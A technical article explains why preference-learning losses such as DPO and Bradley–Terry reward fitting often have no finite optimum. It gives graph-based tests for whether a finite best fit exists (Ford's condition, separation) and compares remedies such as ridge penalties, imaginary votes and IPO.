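# Alignment objectives with no finite optimum: how to detect them, what training does, and how to fix them

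## What it means for a training objective to have no optimum

In machine learning, a loss is a function that assigns a number to every setting of a model's parameters, and training is a search for settings where that number is low. Several of the losses that developers use to align language models (to bring the models' answers closer to what people want) have no minimum at any finite setting of the parameters. These losses keep falling for as long as some probability shrinks towards zero or some reward grows.

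The infimum of a loss is its greatest lower bound, which training may approach without reaching. A finite optimum is a set of finite parameter values at which the loss equals its infimum. The function exp(−w) has infimum 0 but no finite optimum, because it decreases toward 0 as w grows and is positive at every finite w. The function (w − 3)² also has infimum 0, and reaches it at w = 3.

### Policies, rewards and comparisons

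A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a real number, the logit, for each candidate token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, and the policy, π, is the model viewed as a distribution over responses to a prompt. Theorists often simplify by giving each whole response its own logit, as *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) does.

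Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the policy unchanged, since the constant cancels in the division. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so a softmax model with finite logits gives every response a probability above 0.

Preference training starts from a frozen reference model, π_ref, and compares the policy with it, usually by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The reverse KL divergence averages log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, and the forward KL divergence averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference model's. Suppose the reference model assigns probability 0.5 to each of two responses, and the policy assigns them 0.99 and 0.01. The reverse divergence is then 0.64 and the forward divergence is 1.61. If the policy's smaller probability drops to one in a million, the reverse divergence rises only to 0.69, just under its upper limit of log 2, while the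 forward divergence, which has no upper limit, rises to 6.21.

The data are comparisons: an annotator saw two responses to a prompt and chose one, the preferred response, over the other, the rejected response. To connect choices with rewards, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B is

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function.

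Equal rewards give 50%, and a reward gap of 2 gives 88%. No finite gap gives 100%, and much of the trouble starts there.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback goes from comparisons to a policy in two stages. The first fits a reward function by minimising the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). The second looks for the policy with the highest expected reward minus β times the reverse KL divergence from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write out the solution of the second stage, which earlier work had already derived:

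π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the numerators over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If we call the right-hand side q, the quantity to maximise equals β log Z − β KL(π‖q). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = q, so q is the only optimal policy. For example, with two responses at 0.5 each under the reference model, rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 0.5, the weights are in the ratio e² to 1 and the optimal policy assigns the responses probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the rewards are finite and π_ref is positive everywhere, the optimal policy is also positive everywhere.

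Direct preference optimisation (DPO) merges the stages. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula above for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and put that into the Bradley–Terry model. Only the difference of two rewards enters there, so the awkward term β log Z cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l,

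m = β · [log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))]

DPO loss of the pair = −log σ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m))

and training minimises the average over all pairs. The bracket is the log-ratio gap, in natural-log units (nats), and m is the margin. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, presents the gain as practical: no separate reward model and no reinforcement-learning loop, just one loss to differentiate.

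### One pair

For a single comparison, the loss is 0.693 at margin 0, where training starts. It falls to 0.127 at margin 2, 0.0067 at margin 5 and 0.000045 at margin 10, but it never reaches zero. Its slope with respect to the margin m is −σ(−m), which is −0.5 at margin 0 and about −0.000045 at margin 10. Because the slope is negative at every finite margin, a larger margin always lowers the loss, and no finite margin minimizes it.

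These margins correspond to large changes in the policy. With β = 0.1, a common choice, a margin of 2 is a log-ratio gap of 20 nats, and a margin of 10 is a gap of 100 nats. A 20-nat gap means the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of e²⁰, roughly 485 million. The change per token can still be small, since an average of 0.05 nats per token over a 400-token response adds up to 20 nats.

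### Four cases

People often use "no optimum" to describe different situations that call for different remedies. The table separates them. In its last two rows, β is 1 and the reference model gives every response equal probability.

| Case | Example | Lowest value of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Finite infimum, never reached | log(1 + exp(−m)): one pair, one label | 0, approached as m grows |
| No lower bound | log p, minimised to make a text of probability p unlikely | None: it falls to −∞ as p goes to 0 |
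| Many equally good optima | Annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time; a third response C is in no comparison | 0.500, at every policy where A is four times as likely as B |
| One finite optimum | The same 80%, and A and B are the only responses | 0.500, at 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B |

Statisticians have long known of losses that never reach their infimum. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies logistic regression, a linear classifier with the same logistic loss, on data that some straight boundary classifies without error. It shows that no finite setting of the weights can be optimal. If a weight vector classifies every example correctly, the slope of the loss in that vector's direction is a sum of strictly negative terms at every finite setting, whereas a minimum would need a zero slope. Reward models have the same problem,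 because if a reward function ranks every recorded comparison correctly, multiplying all its rewards by a larger constant always lowers the loss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) proves a version of this for graded labels and notes that the same "unbounded solution set" appears in DPO.

A loss with no lower bound is worse behaved. The standard example is unlearning by gradient ascent, which trains a model to forget a text by making that text less likely. Every further drop in the text's probability p improves the objective, and, as *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out, the cross-entropy −log p has no upper limit as p goes to 0. In DPO the gradient on a pair shrinks as its margin grows, but in gradient ascent the slope with respect to the text's logit is 1 − p, which approaches 1 as the text disappears, so the logit falls by about the same amount at every step. *Negative Preference Optimization*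 (2024) derives this constant speed for a linear softmax model and attributes to it the collapse seen in its experiments, where the model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero. *Unlearners Can Lie* reaches the same diagnosis.

Ties between optima can be harmless or harmful. Adding the same constant to all logits, or to all rewards for a prompt, is harmless because it changes the parameters but not the policy. Rafailov and colleagues treat such rewards as equivalent for this reason. Harmful ties occur when the loss depends on only some of the responses. In the third row of the table, policies that give A, B and C probabilities of (0.72, 0.18, 0.10), (0.40, 0.10, 0.50) and (0.004, 0.001, 0.995) have exactly the same loss, yet the last one answers with C 99.5% of the time, even though no annotator ever compared C with anything.

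Shifting the log-probabilities of both responses by the same amount leaves the DPO loss unchanged. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes it as one equation in two unknowns, with a line of solutions. Along that line, the two probabilities can rise only until they sum to 1, but they can keep falling towards zero together. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) likewise notes that the loss does not control how the policy spreads the lost probability over other outputs.

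The loss on a pair has a single finite optimum when annotators sometimes choose A and sometimes B. The votes for B make the loss rise without limit as the margin goes to plus infinity, and the votes for A do the same as it goes to minus infinity, so the minimum lies in between. In the 80% example, it is at a margin of log 4, or 1.39. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO problem has a unique solution when training uses the true preference probabilities and samples every response with positive probability. The solution is guaranteed to be finite if, in addition, no preference is unanimous. Real datasets usually don't meet either of the conditions for uniqueness, because they hold only one or a few labels per pair and a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

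A loss can also belong to two of the cases at once. Suppose the data contain one pair with one label, and a third response is outside the comparison. The loss can then approach its infimum in many ways but never reach it. The probability of the rejected response has to vanish relative to that of the preferred one, but the loss does not determine the probability of the preferred response itself.

### The boundary and infinity

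Whether an optimum exists depends partly on what counts as a possible answer. Suppose a coin lands heads in all of n tosses. The maximum likelihood estimate of its probability of heads is p = 1, but the logit of that probability, log(p/(1 − p)), has no finite value. The logit is 2.2 at p = 0.9, 4.6 at 0.99 and 13.8 at 0.999999, and it rises by about 2.3 with each further nine, without limit. Geyer (2009), in *Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession*, uses the binomial distribution to introduce this problem, in which the estimate exists as a distribution but not as a finite logit.

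The same happens to language models. The set of all distributions over responses has a boundary, made up of the distributions in which some response has probability exactly 0. A softmax model can reach this boundary only with infinite logits, so when the optimal distribution lies on the boundary, the optimum is at infinity in the parameters that training changes. Statisticians handle this by adding the limits to the family of distributions. *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families* (2018) proves that maximum likelihood estimates always exist in the enlarged family. The optimum is then a valid distribution, but no optimiser with finite steps will produce it.

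Software does not always warn the user when the optimum lies at infinity. Geyer gives two examples using the statistics language R. In the first, a logistic regression with 30 data points, R warns that the fit did not converge and that some fitted probabilities are numerically 0 or 1. In the second, a 64-parameter model of a table of counts with 128 cells, the correct estimate also lies at infinity, but R returns an ordinary-looking fit without a warning.

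This explains why papers on DPO can seem to contradict each other. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) consider preference pairs that share no responses, with a separate parameter for each response. They describe the "global minimizers" of the DPO loss as the policies that give every rejected response probability 0 and every preferred response a probability above 0. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes a global optimum reached as the rejected probability goes to 0, whatever the reference model. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives a specific optimum, with probability 0.1 for the preferred response and 0 for the rejected one. Guo and colleagues, however, allow only policies with all probabilities above 0. These policies form an open set, a region without its edge, on which an optimal solution may not exist.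 Soudry and colleagues use both senses within a page. They write that the infimum "is not attained at any finite w" and that gradient descent "converges to the global minimum", by which they mean that the loss goes to zero.

None of these authors is wrong, but they disagree about whether the set includes its edge, where some probabilities are 0. Excluding it is safer for someone who has to run the training, because a run can approach a "global minimiser" that contains a probability of 0 but never reach it. Even with the edge included, the loss is undefined where both probabilities are 0, because their ratio has no value there. Near that point the loss can take any value, depending on how the probabilities approach 0. Fisch and colleagues therefore require the preferred response to keep a positive probability, which can be arbitrarily small because any positive value avoids that point.

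### Where the finite solution goes missing

DPO fits a reward to preference labels, and if all the labels on a pair agree, no finite reward fits them best, so the loss has no finite optimum. The belief that DPO must have an optimum usually comes from the formula for the KL-regularised solution. *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair* (2026), for example, includes a lemma that if the reference model gives every response positive probability, the DPO loss has a unique stationary point, namely the reference probability times exp(reward/β), normalised. The proof relies on the reward-maximisation problem from which DPO is derived. That problem has one solution for any given finite reward, but DPO has to fit its reward to the labels, and a positive reference model doesn't ensure that a finite best fit exists. The paper's convergence rate has the same problem,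 because the bound contains the squared distance from the starting point to the optimum, which is infinite when the optimum lies at infinity.

Lambert writes that, for a given β, DPO "steps directly to the optimal solution implied by the dataset." This is also true only if the dataset implies one.

Azar and colleagues derive the failure from the formula for the solution. If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry model can fit this only with an infinite reward gap, and putting that gap into the formula gives B probability 0 at any strength β of the KL penalty. Showing that β cannot prevent the divergence requires a separate proof, which belongs with the tests for DPO. The failure can also occur when only the sampled annotators all prefer A. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A about half the time, and with a single annotator the labels are always unanimous.

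The two-stage method trains on the same unanimous labels, so its first stage, fitting the reward model, has no finite optimum either. Azar and colleagues observe that in practice the reward model is underfitted, which keeps its rewards finite, and that developers often regularise it on purpose. With finite rewards, the second stage has a finite solution close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection. I don't think this is a general argument for two stages, because the protection depends on someone stopping the first stage early or regularising it.

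### What the loss leaves undecided

When a loss is convex and has one finite optimum, the choice of optimiser affects only how long training takes, provided training runs long enough. Without a finite optimum, the optimiser can also affect which solution training approaches. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) observes that on separable data there are in general infinitely many directions in which the parameters can go to infinity while the loss goes to zero, so the loss alone does not determine the direction. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to the direction of the classifier with the widest gap between the classes. They add that adaptive methods such as Adam, which are usually used to train language models, change the outcome. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) extends the analysis to methods that measure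 the size of a step differently, and shows that the direction depends on the measure. These theorems are about linear classifiers, and language models are far from linear, but making a model larger does not give the loss a finite optimum.

When a training objective has no optimum, early stopping helps determine the resulting policy, in addition to its usual role of limiting overfitting. Two teams may use the same comparisons, reference model and β but get different policies because one trains for a single pass over the data and the other for five. The longer run has the lower loss, but it is no closer to an intended policy because the objective does not define one. A complete record of such a run therefore needs the optimiser, learning-rate schedule and number of steps as well as the data, loss and β.

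## Testing whether a reward model has a finite best fit

A reward model's scores can stay finite even when the labels on one pair are unanimous, because comparisons with other responses can limit the gap between the two rewards. In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford published the exact condition under which the scores stay finite in the Bradley–Terry model.

### Ford's condition

Suppose each response has its own freely adjustable reward. Ford showed that finite best-fitting rewards exist if and only if, however the responses are split into two groups, some response in each group has beaten one in the other. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) restates this condition using the comparison graph, which has an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. The graph must be strongly connected, meaning that a path along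 the arrows leads from any response to any other.

If one group of responses has beaten the other and never lost to it, raising all the winning group's rewards by the same amount leaves the gaps within each group unchanged and lowers the loss of every comparison between the groups, so no finite set of rewards is the best fit. If the graph is strongly connected, a path of arrows leads from the response with the lowest reward to the one with the highest. As the gap between those two rewards grows without limit, some winner's reward on the path must fall without limit below that of the response it beat, and the loss of that comparison goes to infinity. The minimum therefore lies at finite rewards, and it is unique up to a constant added to all of them.

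A single unbeaten or winless item breaks the condition. Yan's example is the 2008 National Football League season, in which the Detroit Lions won no games and so have no finite rating. The condition can also fail when every item has at least one win and one loss. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) gives an example with four teams. Teams a and b play twice and win one game each, c and d do the same, and a beats c in the only game between the two pairs. The best fit makes a and b infinitely stronger than c and d, so b is certain to beat d, though they have never played each other.

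The total loss in this example approaches 4 log 2, or about 0.55 per game, while the gap between the groups grows forever. So a training loss that levels off above zero is not evidence of a finite optimum.

### Finding which rewards diverge

Butler and Whelan give a procedure that locates the trouble before any fitting starts. It computes the transitive closure of the graph, which has an arrow from X to Y wherever the original has a path from X to Y. The standard algorithm takes time proportional to the cube of the number of items. Each pair of items then falls into one of three classes:

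- If paths lead both ways, the fitted probability of a win lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- If a path leads only from X to Y, the fitted probability that X wins is 1.
- If no path leads either way, every probability fits equally well, because the data give no basis for comparing the two.

After removing the comparisons with a fitted probability of 1, one can fit the rest in the ordinary way. Skipping this step wastes time. Butler and Whelan note that when an iterative fit reaches its iteration limit, the usual reason is that some estimates do not exist.

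The procedure applies a 1984 result by Albert and Anderson, who showed that whether a logistic regression has finite estimates depends on how well its predictors can separate the outcomes. The Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression in which each comparison has a +1 for the winner, a −1 for the loser and zeros elsewhere. For this model, their three cases correspond to none, some or all of the arrows in the comparison graph lying on a cycle, where two opposite votes on one pair also count as a cycle.

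| Case | Arrows on a cycle | Best-fitting rewards | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete separation | None | All recorded gaps diverge | 0, never reached |
| Quasi-complete separation | Some | The gaps of the other arrows diverge | Above 0, never reached |
| Overlap | All | Finite | Above 0, reached |

### Three responses and one contrary vote

Suppose annotators cast one vote each for A over B, B over C and A over C. These preferences contain no cycle. If A, B and C get rewards of t, 0 and −t, the total loss is 0.27 at t = 2, 0.013 at t = 5 and 0.00009 at t = 10. The loss keeps falling as t grows, so no finite t is the best.

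Now add a single vote for C over A. The arrows A→B, B→C and C→A form a cycle through all three responses, so finite rewards exist. At the best fit, each response's expected number of wins equals the number it actually had. A has two wins in three comparisons, one of them against B and two against C, which gives

σ(t) + 2σ(2t) = 2

With y = exp(t), this simplifies to y³ = y + 2, which gives y ≈ 1.52 and rewards of about 0.42, 0 and −0.42. The fitted chance of preferring A to C is 70%, even though the two direct votes are split, because the votes involving B favour A.

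Not every extra vote would make the best fit finite. A vote for C over B would create a cycle between B and C, but A would still have no losses, so its reward would still go to infinity.

### Language-model comparisons

Ford's condition suits competitions in which the same players meet repeatedly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts two uses of the Bradley-Terry model in AI. The public chatbot arena, where people vote between answers from two anonymous systems, had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 systems, over 26,000 per system on average. In reward modelling, annotators typically compare each response only once, so N responses yield only N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

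If every response in a dataset appears in only one comparison, each has either won or lost its only comparison, so no arrow in the comparison graph lies on a cycle. If the model can also set each response's reward independently, the reward gap in every recorded comparison diverges.

Collecting more responses per prompt does not fix this. An annotator's ranking of four responses yields six comparisons, but they cannot form a cycle. Comparisons derived from numerical scores cannot form one either. Cycles appear only when labels conflict, for example when several annotators disagree about the same responses.

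*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example of how a rarely compared response can distort the fitted rewards. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. The first response wins that single comparison with probability 0.73, and its fitted advantage over the third is then infinite. If the third wins instead, which has probability 0.27, a policy that follows the fitted rewards ends up choosing it, even though the other 1,000 comparisons show that the first response is good.

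More data of the same kind would not help. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any dataset size above 500, there is a three-response problem where the fitted rewards have at least a 0.09 probability of doing arbitrarily worse than the true rewards, measured by expected loss on new comparisons. In their construction, the rare pair's share of the data shrinks as the dataset grows. If each pair's share stays fixed, the fitted rewards converge to the true ones, as in classical theory. Language-model data look more like the construction, because new comparisons mostly involve new responses.

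### From the graph to the features

A real reward model computes rewards with shared weights instead of fitting a separate reward to each response. A network turns the prompt and response into a vector of features h, and a final layer, the head, computes the reward as w·h. If training changes only w, the features stay fixed and the fit is a logistic regression on feature differences, as Sun and colleagues explain. The loss has no finite optimum if and only if some w makes w·d at least zero for every comparison and positive for at least one, where d is the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one.

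A computer can check this exactly with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem with fast standard solvers. One version is

maximise s₁ + … + sₙ, subject to w·dᵢ ≥ sᵢ and 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ 1 for each comparison i

The maximum equals the number of comparisons whose reward gap diverges. A finite optimum exists if the maximum is 0, and separation is complete if it is n.

The graph test is still useful as the limiting case of a network with unlimited capacity. In any reward model, however large, the reward gaps around a cycle must add up to zero, so they cannot all grow together. If there is no cycle, a sufficiently flexible network can rank everything correctly. The linear program covers a fixed set of features, and a network trained end to end lies somewhere between these two cases.

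A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives a rough estimate of how many comparisons it takes before fixed features can no longer separate the data. For k features in general position and labels set by coin tosses, the chance of complete separation is one half at 2k comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used open model, has 4,096 features in its last layer, so its chance is one half at 8,192 comparisons. Real labels are far more consistent than coin tosses, so larger datasets can be separable too. Training the features as well as the head raises the limit further.

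If a fully trained network ranks every training comparison correctly, the data are separable and the loss has no finite optimum, since increasing the weights in the head can always scale up the rewards and lower the loss further. Accuracy below 100% doesn't show that a finite optimum exists, because training may not yet have found the separating solution, or separation may be quasi-complete.

Finite scores at the end of a run do not prove that an optimum exists. Fujii (2023), in *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating*, trained a small network on pairs of handwritten digits in which the higher digit always won. The digit 2 never loses to the digit 1, so separate ratings for the ten digits would diverge. The network instead gave images of a 1 an average score of 2.83 and images of a 2 an average of 6.41, a gap that corresponds to a 97% chance that the 2 wins. Fujii attributes the finite gap to ambiguous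 handwriting. That is plausible, but training also stopped after five epochs (passes over the data), possibly while the gap was still growing, and the experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

Theorems that guarantee good reward models tend to exclude the divergence by assumption. Sun and colleagues cap the error measure so that an infinite error counts as finite. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, bound the rewards in advance. They also extend the idea of a connected comparison graph to linear and neural reward models, using a number that measures how well the comparisons determine the differences between candidate reward functions. When each response has its own free reward, this number reduces to an eigenvalue of the graph that is positive whenever the graph is connected, whichever way its arrows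 point. A high value therefore means the rewards are easier to estimate once they are bounded, but it does not show that the fit is finite without a bound.

### What more epochs should do

On separable data, further epochs keep widening the reward gaps, at a speed that depends on the optimiser. The effect on new comparisons follows from a small calculation. Suppose the model ranks a share e of new pairs wrongly and gives every pair a gap of the same size g. The expected loss per pair is

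(1 − e) log(1 + exp(−g)) + e log(1 + exp(g))

and it is lowest at g = log((1 − e)/e). With 25% errors, the best gap is 1.1 and the loss there is 0.56. At a gap of 5 the loss is 1.26, and at 10 it is 2.5, although the model ranks exactly as many pairs correctly as before. Test loss can therefore rise steeply while test accuracy stays flat, and a developer who watches only accuracy will miss it.

The size of the gaps also affects the reinforcement-learning stage, where the optimal policy depends on the reward divided by β. Doubling all the rewards therefore has the same effect as halving β. If the reward fit has no finite optimum, training the reward model for longer while keeping the same β effectively weakens the KL penalty, because the gaps keep growing. A value of β is then hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards it was chosen for.

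### Measured scores and calibration

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the clearest measurements of growth in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They trained reward models from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families on 51,200 comparisons. In two models with 3 billion parameters, the distance between the features of preferred and rejected responses grew throughout a single epoch, as did its spread across pairs. The length of the head's weight vector stayed near its starting value of 1. The gradient on the head is σ(−gap) times the feature difference, so it is small early on, when the features of the two responses are still close, and small again later, when the gap is wide. The growth happens in the body of the network, so a penalty on the head alone would not stop it.

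Pukdee and colleagues measured the resulting gaps in 2026. They trained a linear head on frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct features for each of four public datasets, using 10,000 comparisons from each. They tested all four heads on comparisons from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, that a stronger reward model had relabelled. The last column below gives the common gap that would minimise the test loss at the measured accuracy, calculated with the formula above.

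| Training data | Average reward gap | Test accuracy | Gap that fits this accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 74.0% | 1.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 74.8% | 1.1 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 78.4% | 1.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 82.2% | 1.5 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 11.3 means one contrary vote in about 77,000. A sevenfold difference even on matching data makes overconfidence likely, though the averages do not prove it, because a calibrated model could have very large gaps on easy pairs and tiny ones on hard pairs. These heads have 4,096 features for 10,000 comparisons. That is close to Cover's halfway point, where even random labels are separable half the time, so separable training data would not be surprising.

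The evidence on multiple epochs is older and less consistent. Zhu and colleagues build on a 2022 observation by OpenAI researchers that a reward model's test loss can get worse after one epoch. However, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained small reward models of 44 million parameters for five epochs and found only minor variation in validation loss. That variation did not predict which models a policy could later exploit. The model with the highest validation loss did not suffer over-optimisation, while others with lower losses did. The labels in that experiment had no noise, which may explain part of the difference, because wider gaps do less harm when there are fewer errors. Both results concern models that are now several generations old, and the 2025 and 2026 measurements cover the growth and size of the gaps, not test loss at each epoch.

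Calibration studies from 2026 have mixed results. They use the expected calibration error, the average difference between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) evaluated the reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and found that calibration and accuracy are positively but imperfectly correlated. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports errors of 10.6% and 5.2% for two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model that predicts a distribution over quality grades, compared with 26.7% for a baseline. The baseline was plain Qwen-2.5-32B, and accuracy also rose from 70% to 91%, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing the Bradley–Terry loss.

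*WildReward* (2026) reaches a calibration error of only 2.8% after rescaling its score gaps. It fits a multiplier and an offset for the gaps on half of the test data and measures calibration on the other half. The low error shows that the relative sizes of the gaps carry information, but not that the raw scores had the right scale. The method takes little compute and works with any reward model. The multiplier has a finite best value as long as the model ranks some of the held-out comparisons correctly and some wrongly, which is Albert and Anderson's overlap condition in one dimension.

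### Penalties, priors and limits

The oldest remedy is a ridge penalty, also known as a Gaussian prior, which adds (λ/2) times the sum of the squared rewards to the loss. The penalty grows without limit in every direction, so the loss has a unique finite optimum for any comparison graph. For one isolated pair with one label, the optimal reward gap is 2.1 at λ = 0.1, 3.9 at λ = 0.01 and 5.8 at λ = 0.001. In a neural reward model, the penalty should apply to the rewards themselves. If it applies only to the head's weights, the rest of the network can enlarge the features while those weights shrink, and the reward gap can still diverge.

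Another approach is to add imaginary votes. Conner and Grant proposed in 2000 to add a small number ε of wins in each direction between every two items, which makes any graph strongly connected. Yan found that the choice of ε could change the ranking. In an example with four items, the second item ranked above the fourth at ε = 0.1 and below it at ε = 0.5. Yan's version adds imaginary votes only to pairs that annotators have compared, and in the same example it gave one ranking for every ε from 0.001 to 2. This version requires the graph to be connected when the direction of the arrows is ignored, which is a weaker requirement than strong connectivity. Language-model data fail even this requirement when a prompt has several pairs that share no responses. The reward gap within each pair becomes finite, but the rewards of different pairs remain incomparable unless shared features connect them.

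Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, build a prior into a neural reward model. Their model reads a few example comparisons along with the pair to be judged. It outputs a distribution over the preference probability instead of a single value, and a penalty of weight λ keeps this distribution close to a fixed Beta distribution. They prove that the loss on a pair has a unique minimum. With a uniform prior, the average preference probability there is

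(1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ)

At λ = 0.1 this is 0.917, which corresponds to a reward gap of log 11, or about 2.4. Yan's method gives an isolated pair a gap of log(1 + 1/ε), which is also log 11 at ε = 0.1. The two remedies, one for sports leagues and one for language models, give the same result on an isolated pair, and at 0.1 both treat a unanimous label as eleven votes to one.

The 2026 paper also tests whether the penalty matters in practice, by reversing a varying share of the example comparisons and checking whether the model follows the reversed preference at the same rate. With 32 examples, the average mismatch was 0.26 for a Bradley–Terry loss, 0.25 for the new loss without the penalty and 0.14 with a constant penalty. The improvement therefore comes from the penalty, not from predicting a distribution. The test measures calibration to the examples in the prompt, not to how often people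 agree about a given pair.

Limiting the range of rewards also gives a finite best fit. If all rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the best fit to the original three votes on A, B and C is 1, 0 and −1. The votes determine only the order of these rewards, and the limit determines their scale. If the limit is imposed by a smooth squashing function such as the hyperbolic tangent, which never reaches its limits, the rewards stay bounded but the parameters behind them can still diverge.

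| Votes on A, B and C | Remedy | Best-fitting rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, A over C | None | Diverge |
| The same and C over A | None | 0.42, 0, −0.42 |
| The original three | Ridge penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.76, 0, −1.76 |
| The original three | Imaginary votes, ε = 0.1 | 1.81, 0, −1.81 |
| The original three | Rewards between −1 and 1 | 1, 0, −1 |

Some popular regularisers can improve training even though they don't create a finite optimum. In their 2025 study of robustness, Hong and colleagues penalise the square of the average reward in a batch, which pulls that average towards zero. Rewards of 5 and −5 average zero, and so do 500 and −500, so the penalty doesn't stop the gap between rewards from growing. Yet accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, rose by more than 5%, and a policy trained against the improved reward model wrote answers 40% shorter while winning more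 comparisons.

The same study tested two losses that do have finite optima for a separable pair. One is the hinge loss, which is zero once the gap exceeds a chosen threshold. The other divides the gap by the square root of r(preferred)² + r(rejected)², which caps the result at √2 however large the rewards become. The study reports that the batch penalty generalised better than either, so a loss with a finite optimum does not necessarily produce a better reward model.

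Each of these remedies has an adjustable strength, which largely determines how confident the model becomes on pairs with a single label. This strength can't be chosen by how well the model fits the training comparisons, because a lower penalty always fits them better. It can be chosen using held-out comparisons, because the model ranks some of them wrongly and too much confidence in those rankings raises the loss. Soft labels and the iterative data smoothing that Zhu and colleagues propose change the targets instead of the penalty, but their strength must also be chosen.

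## Testing whether a direct preference loss has a finite optimum

The tests for reward models also work for DPO, because DPO minimises the same Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. Azar and colleagues prove that if some finite reward function minimises this loss, DPO has the same optimal policy as reinforcement learning with that reward, even when real preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. If no finite reward function minimises it, DPO has no finite optimum either. So when every response has its own logit, DPO has a finite optimum exactly when every recorded comparison lies on a cycle of the comparison graph. A dataset with one pair and one label per prompt has no cycles, so in that case DPO has no finite optimum.

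### Why β cannot supply the optimum

Azar and colleagues rewrite reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO as a single problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both maximize the policy's average log-odds of being preferred, log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability of being preferred, minus β times the reverse KL divergence from the reference model. The log-odds grow very fast as q nears 100%. Raising q from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3.

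If everyone prefers A to B, the log-odds of preferring A are infinite, but the KL penalty for dropping B altogether is finite. When the reference model gives each response probability 0.5, the penalty is β log 2, which is about 693 at β = 1,000. The infinite gain outweighs this penalty at every β, so B ends up with probability 0.

β works as intended unless preferences are unanimous. At β = 10, the optimal odds of A against B are 1.6 to 1 if 99% of people prefer A, 2 to 1 if 99.9% do, and infinite if everyone does.

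This argument relies on the formula for the optimal policy, but the same conclusion also follows directly from the DPO loss. At every finite margin, increasing the margin further lowers the loss. The margin is β times the log-ratio gap, so a larger β only reduces the gap needed for a given loss. For example, a margin of 5 requires a gap of 50 nats at β = 0.1 and 5 nats at β = 1. Fisch and colleagues write that β can limit the speed of the approach but "cannot alter the final destination".

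*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) concludes that losses like DPO's are reasonably well behaved in practice because few real preferences are unanimous. But training uses recorded votes, which can be unanimous by chance, and collecting more votes per pair reduces this only slowly. If 80% of people prefer A, ten annotators will all choose A 11% of the time, and bringing that share below one in a thousand would take 31 votes per pair.

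### Experiments with three responses

Azar and colleagues tested the argument on a policy with three responses, a, b and c, each with its own logit. They trained it for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.01, drawing nine comparisons per step, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. They compared DPO with their method, IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one.

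In the first dataset, a beats b, b beats c and a beats c. These are the same three votes that sent the rewards to infinity in the reward-model example. DPO pushed the probability of a to 1 at every β tested, with hardly any variation between seeds. IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large. With a uniform reference model, IPO's optimum gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at β = 1, and 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001 at β = 0.1. If c had beaten a instead, the votes would have formed a cycle and the uniform policy would have been the optimum for both IPO and DPO.

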